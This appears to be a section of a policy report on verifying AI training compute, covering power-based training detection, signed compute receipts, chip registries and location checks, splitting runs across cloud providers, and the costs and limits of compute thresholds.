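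A less detailed method measures only the power use of the whole building. During ordinary large-scale training, chips work in sync, so their power use rises and falls with each training step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data-centre power use and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate.

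Of eight ways an operator might hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small training tests, this technique required 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality, so an operator using it would need more unverified compute to train the same model.

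Training runs below a compute threshold are legal, so besides detecting training, the verifier has to find out how much compute each run used and whether several runs belong to the same model.

### Signed compute receipts

Hardware that follows data from chip to chip could answer both questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip, signs statements with a secret key, and erases the key if someone tries to open the enclosure.

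A signed compute receipt records what data a chip processed, how it processed them and how many operations contributed to the result. The system can combine receipts to reveal less detail. For example, if three chips performed 4 × 10^22, 3 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP for a model, the developer could show a regulator a signed statement that the total was below 10^23 FLOP, without disclosing each chip's amount.

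Petrie and Aarne describe how this could work across a cluster:

1. The operator switches each chip off long enough to clear its memory. When it restarts, the guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its operation counter to zero.
2. The processor keeps a log with a separate count for every session that could have contributed to its data.
3. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches the log.
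4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, the processor issues a signed certificate containing the log.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 500 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 300 more and sends its result back, and A then performs another 200. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 800, which already includes A's first 500, to its own 500, then add 200 and reach 1,500. The log instead lists 700 for A and 300 for B, giving the correct total of 1,000. Developers can merge certificates from different sites the same way. A log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

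To get a model's total training compute, the verifier follows the receipts back to the model's initial random parameters and adds up the compute they record. This would expose a developer who declared one training run as several, because the second declared run would start from parameters that have a log of the first. But if a developer imports a checkpoint without its receipts, the verifier can't tell how much compute produced it.

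Petrie and Aarne propose treating such a file as unexplained external data. An auditor could examine it and confirm its hash, or the system could make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10^27 in ten stages would require more than two years of waiting. The system would allow small amounts of unexplained data but keep a running total of them.

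The log counts all operations that could have influenced a result, so unrelated work in the same session can make the total too high. The total may be too low if a chip generates text, rejects it and sends nothing, even though that work may count under EU rules. The whole method assumes that each guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations accurately. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power consumption, but power consumption has the weaknesses described above.

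Operators could also use receipts to account for their compute. If receipts for training, inference, simulations and idle time add up to a site's full capacity, no capacity is left for a hidden run. Any chip without a guarantee processor would still count toward the unverified remainder.

### Mixed, old and privately owned chips

Only some of these methods are available now, and hardware with many owners makes each one harder to use:

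| Method | Current state | Main difficulty with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of cloud logs and bills | Possible with existing records | Each audit covers one provider |
| Re-execution of samples | Tested in research; trusted clusters are proposed | Needs suitable chips and every user's code |
| Network limits | Possible with existing equipment | Low-communication training may fit within them |
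| Power and current sensors | Laboratory tests and simulations | Each chip type may need its own measurements |
| Signed receipts | Detailed proposal | Every chip needs special hardware |

Cloud audits are the easiest place to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers apply the hardware-side formula to each large customer and compare the sum of the customer's jobs with its billed hours. If the provider is honest, this check could reveal hours that a customer left out of its total.

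Physical measurements are especially hard to use with mixed hardware. Kimpson's recordings came from one H200, while Ross's protein-model experiment used nine types of GPU. A verifier would probably need recordings for each type of GPU and each kind of permitted work. Receipts are easier to combine because they already count operations, but every type of chip would need a compatible guarantee processor. If one chip in the run lacked one, its results would enter the system as unexplained data.

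Old chips can be important even if nobody would choose them for the most advanced models. Over 90 days, 1,000 A100s can perform up to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the example's limit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding the processors to existing chips would be faster, but the added processors might be easier to tamper with. Replacing old chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

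Existing chip security features could serve as a stopgap. Some chips support confidential computing, which lets outsiders confirm which program is running without seeing its data. Petrie and Aarne report that the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are using such features to build records of how a model was trained. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies.

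Privately owned chips are the hardest to include. Scher and Thiergart would exclude most GPUs not designed for data centres, to avoid monitoring people who pose little risk. One gaming card is harmless by this measure, but about 780 RTX 4090s running at peak speed for 90 days could perform 10^24 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, this would take about 3,100 cards, and a verifier is unlikely to put a current probe on each one.

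Checks on returned results can show that volunteers did at least as much work as a project declared, but not that the project declared everything, because nobody has a total for the volunteers' chip time to compare with the declared amount. A consortium that wanted to understate its compute could leave some volunteers out of its records, and compute accounting at its data centres wouldn't reveal the omission.

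## Compute kept out of the count, and how it can be found

If a consortium leaves its volunteers' compute out of the declared total, hundreds of people still know they took part. Compute missing from one record usually appears in another, and where to look depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Record that could reveal it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that nobody registered | Production and sales records, customs data, electricity use | Chip makers, distributors, customs authorities, power companies |
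| Parts of one run at different providers | Chip-hours per customer, matched by date | Each cloud provider, for its own machines |
| An owner who appears under another name or in another country | Company ownership records, payments, payrolls | Company registries, banks, tax authorities |

Unregistered hardware is the most serious gap, because the compute accounting in the previous section starts from a list of sites, and a site that isn't on the list has no unverified remainder to examine. When a developer splits a run among providers, every record may be accurate, but none shows the total. Hidden ownership can then prevent a regulator from adding the records up correctly. If one developer rents under three names, a regulator who totals compute by customer will get three small totals.

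### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads that run in parallel at different cloud providers, to avoid government oversight. The term comes from banking. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so someone can deposit $27,000 without triggering a report by putting $9,000 into each of three banks.

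Splitting deposits to avoid bank reporting rules is a crime in the US even if the money was earned legally. The AI laws described earlier have no equivalent offence, but a developer that splits a training run still has the same duties. A developer that uses 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three providers has trained a model with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify the European Commission. Many developers have innocent reasons to use several providers, such as price or a shortage of chips.

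*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes copying the system banks use. Cloud companies would verify large customers' identities, log their usage, report suspicious activity and let regulators inspect the records. This would help with a customer who behaves suspiciously at one provider, but in the example above, none of the three providers has anything suspicious to report.

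Someone therefore has to combine the providers' figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, or to accredited auditors. It adds that the audits would probably need an information-sharing platform among providers, because a customer could use several at once. Reports every six months would be enough to establish that a duty had applied, but too infrequent to stop a short run such as INTELLECT-1's, which took 42 days and could have started and finished between two reports.

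Even a complete sum gives only an upper limit on the size of any one run. A company that rents from three providers may be serving a chatbot on one and training unrelated models on the other two. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, argue that a method based on realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities can detect structuring efficiently, including in a range of adversarial scenarios. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that their argument relies on each provider knowing what kind of work its own GPUs are doing. The method fails if customers can disguise training as something else.

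Kimpson's example of a classifier that caught only 43% of one type of disguised fine-tuning suggests that this is a real weakness. Ansari notes that classifiers also become less accurate when training is spread across providers. Still, if one customer's combined hours are enough to pass a threshold, a regulator has good reason to ask the developer for its training logs, even without proof of a single run.

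The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than the arithmetic. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with other rules, particularly on privacy. Providers also compete, and few would want to show each other their customer lists. Reporting only identities and chip-hours to a regulator would avoid much of this. The proposed US identity rule has not taken effect. Ansari rates the providers' own records as usable today and identity checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

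### The strictest proposal

Sharing information among cloud companies doesn't help find hardware outside the cloud. The most demanding plan for finding that hardware is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that argues superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. No government has adopted the treaty.

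The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and how they are connected. They would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require two weeks' notice and approval.

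Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 partly because a cluster of that size would train slowly. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. One unregistered cluster is therefore too slow to be much use for a forbidden run, but several training one model together would be faster.

Rahman (2026) simulated this possibility in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware that stays below every proposed registration limit. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above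 10^26 FLOP. He also thinks the extra cost makes this kind of evasion unattractive at present.

In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say they think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find. The treaty's registration limit therefore falls in the range where detection is weakest, and it can work only in combination with other measures.

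### Finding the hardware

A chip registry gives each chip an identifier and records who holds it, from the factory until its destruction. Even an incomplete registry can show how many chips are missing. If a manufacturer has shipped 1,000,000 chips, owners have registered 985,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 10,000, the regulator knows that 5,000 are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until its destruction is certified, so an owner can't remove chips from the registry by declaring them faulty.

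Registries work best for new chips. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could begin with a short list of sources. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because the financial and supply-chain records that investigators normally use may not exist for them.

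Rahman argues that a registry is especially effective against distributed training, which needs more chips for the same model because it is less efficient. That advantage shrinks if a developer can combine new chips with old, unregistered ones, as the methods for mixed hardware allow. Ansari rates registries as near-term but considers customs data usable already, since unusual trade through intermediary countries can point to diverted chips.

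Location verification would show whether a registered chip is still where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Network delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

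Timing-based location checks are precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but usually not which building it is in. Rahman's claim that widespread location checks would "preclude distributed training" therefore goes too far if the checks rely on timing alone. They would show which chips had moved a long way or stopped responding, but investigators would still have to find them.

The cost seems modest. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Ansari notes that the H100 already has security features that could support such checks, but Rahman warns that many deployed chips lack the necessary firmware. The draft treaty estimates that developing robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years, and that retrofitting existing chips would then take perhaps another one to two years, if somebody is already tracking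 them. Barnett would require new chips to prove their location to work. That closes an obvious gap, but it could shut down an honest university's cluster when its network connection fails.

Rahman also wants registration limits to cover memory as well as speed. A site's memory determines how large a model it can hold, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A limit based only on speed allows a small site to train a larger model than the limit's designers intended. He proposes a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. In his simulation, adding this limit makes a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive and requires roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

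Rahman describes the draft treaty as counting only speed, but the current text includes the same memory limit, so Scher and colleagues seem to have adopted his amendment. Rahman rates the burden as low, partly because he says only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes would have to register. But his own limit is lower than that, since ten of Nvidia's H200s, with 1,410 gigabytes between them, would already exceed it.

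### Finding the people and the money

Having more sites also means having more people who know about them. Someone has to install the machines, maintain them and pay the electricity bills, and any of these people could report the operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance a year of being reported, independently of the others. The chance that at least one report arrives within a year is:

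1 − 0.98^(number of sites)

If each site independently had a 2% chance of producing a whistleblower, the chance of at least one would be 33% with 20 sites and 87% with 100. A memory limit that forces a developer to use five times as many sites would therefore also make whistleblowing more likely. The real chances are unknown, and they aren't independent if the same trusted team looks after every site.

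Reward programmes can increase whistleblower reports. Rahman takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The programme needs no new hardware, so it would work with old chips. It is much less effective against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to report.

The US is close to having a similar scheme for smuggled chips. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a press release from Senator Mark Warner's office. The House version would pay 10–30% of fines above $1 million and allow people who aren't US citizens to claim, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee approved that version 43–1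 in April, and in late May the Senate's bill was waiting in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The rewards are only for reporting illegal exports, so someone who reported an undeclared training run on legally purchased chips would get nothing. Rahman therefore proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

Financial investigators can also look for undeclared training by tracing the spending behind it. Training a very large model costs millions or billions of dollars in chips, buildings and wages. An investigator could compare a company's purchases with the hardware it has declared, or find out that several customers of different cloud providers have the same owner. Rahman points out that authorities already catch people who split bank deposits, and he expects purchases this large to be easy to detect when a private company makes them in a market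 economy.

Tracing payments is probably the best way to find hidden owners, and it relies mostly on powers that authorities already have. But it works poorly for smuggled chips with no formal records, for governments that can pay from secret budgets, and for hardware that nobody paid to use, such as GPUs volunteered to a project.

If these methods raise suspicion, inspectors can carry out a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Finding one site may produce evidence that leads to the others. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue when some machines drop out.

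Ansari rates physical inspections as usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. They also need legal authority. Under the draft treaty's governance rules, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections. The council's first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so those rules on their own would seem to let either country block an inspection of its own sites.

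### How the countermeasures compare

Rahman rated most of these measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. Ansari independently rated some of them by technical readiness:

| Measure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups (Rahman) | Effect on states (Rahman) | Burden (Rahman) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Near-term |
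| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Not rated |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Not rated |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Usable today |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | Not rated |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | Not rated |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. Barnett is slightly more open to traffic monitoring and suggests internet companies could look for suspicious patterns, but accepts that a competent opponent might defeat it. Kryś and colleagues think traffic records could help reveal parallel structuring, though this would be difficult unless the providers compared what they saw.

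None of the measures scores better than "medium" against a state. Rahman proposes combining them, and notes that Baker and colleagues also include whistleblowers and conventional intelligence among their six layers of verification. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that the combined methods make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. That is plausible for a company with many employees and ordinary bank accounts, but the conclusion is a judgement rather than a measured detection rate. Rahman, Barnett and the draft treaty also come from MIRI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

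### The cost to legitimate projects

Scher and colleagues expect their limit to have little effect on hobbyists, because very few people own more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They overlook people who pool their hardware. The draft's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. If the 200 volunteers in the report's opening example each have an RTX 4090, together they have about 33 H100-equivalents. Read literally, the draft would require those cards to be in declared facilities, which would rule out training on home computers at this scale.

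The approval rules would be just as difficult to apply. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present at the training facility and give written approval. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis's 2026 run both exceeded that threshold, and neither took place at a single facility that inspectors could visit. Many participants in Covenant-72B would have needed to register individually, since a machine with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

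Universities would face the approval rules for fairly small models, such as the 7-billion-parameter example in an earlier section, which used 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, although research centres routinely do this. Scher and colleagues accept that the inconvenience of separating them might outweigh the benefit.

Barnett's recommendations are milder and meant for the present, but one of them would still hurt small organisations. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. Researchers could still rent chips, and cloud companies would have records of the hours. However, universities would have less hardware to lend through pools such as OSPool, and small cloud providers might struggle to buy chips. Kryś and colleagues list reducing the concentration of power as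 a benefit of decentralised AI, and this policy would work against that.

Reporting by cloud providers could be much lighter if it covered only large customers. For example, providers could report any customer that used more than 10^24 FLOP in a year, or about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The 412 research groups on the National Research Platform used an average of 16,000 GPU-hours each, so nearly all of them would be far below this threshold. A developer would have to split a 10^25 FLOP run across more than ten providers to stay out of every report. Small providers would have little to report, since few of their customers would use that much compute.

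### Do compute thresholds survive?

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, apparently from autumn 2024. If a rule requires identity checks above a certain amount of compute, he argued, anyone who wants to avoid the checks can work out from the rule how small to make each part of a run. He acknowledged that his scenario was uncertain, because nobody knew whether a run could be divided among data centres with different owners, how many sites it could use, or whether it could mix different kinds of chips.

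Experiments have since resolved much of this, at least on a small scale. INTELLECT-1 used machines from 30 companies and individuals, and Google mixed two generations of its own chips. But even Covenant-72B's training compute was only about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the American ones. Ball was right about the direction, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the method at the scale where the thresholds apply.

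Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, thought fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites, so governments had few companies to watch. By sharing information, cloud companies could catch a developer that split its training among them.

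One of the article's supporting arguments relied on separate data centres needing huge amounts of new fibre-optic cable, which would be easy to spot. That argument is weaker now because low-communication training removes much of that need. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to spread out. INTELLECT-2 supports that warning, since contributors' machines did 82% of its computation.

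The central claim about ownership has held up better. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that the vast majority of AI computing power was still in relatively few large data centres. But he argues that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share. If the world had 4 million H100s and regulators knew the location of 99% of them, the other 40,000 could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Using them to train a frontier model would be far from easy, because one developer would have to control most of them and overcome the inefficiency of training across many sites.

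Kryś and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need, so export controls remain relevant. Rahman's finding that distributed training needs more hardware supports this. Smuggling weakens export controls, though Ansari cites an assessment that they have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips. But export controls only restrict who can buy chips across a border, so they don't help a regulator count the compute of a domestic developer that rents its chips legally from three companies.

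Fixed thresholds also become less effective as training becomes more efficient, wherever the chips are. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end. Ball raised the same objection in 2024, and it may prove more damaging to fixed thresholds than his argument about splitting runs. Even if a registry helps find hidden chips, developers could still train more capable models with a legal amount of compute.

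For the next few years, thresholds should still work reasonably well for the largest models, because the companies that train them are well known and need enormous amounts of hardware. Thresholds are less reliable for runs just above 10^25 FLOP, because more developers could carry them out and no authority combines the cloud companies' records.

There is evidence of chip smuggling, but none of the studies discussed here documents a developer dividing a training run to stay below a compute threshold. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to try. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the US reporting policy lasted 15 months, the European Commission gained its power to impose fines in August 2026, and a split run would look like ordinary business to each provider. The organisers of the large runs known to have used many owners' hardware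 announced them and, in most cases, published the token counts that allow outsiders to estimate the compute.
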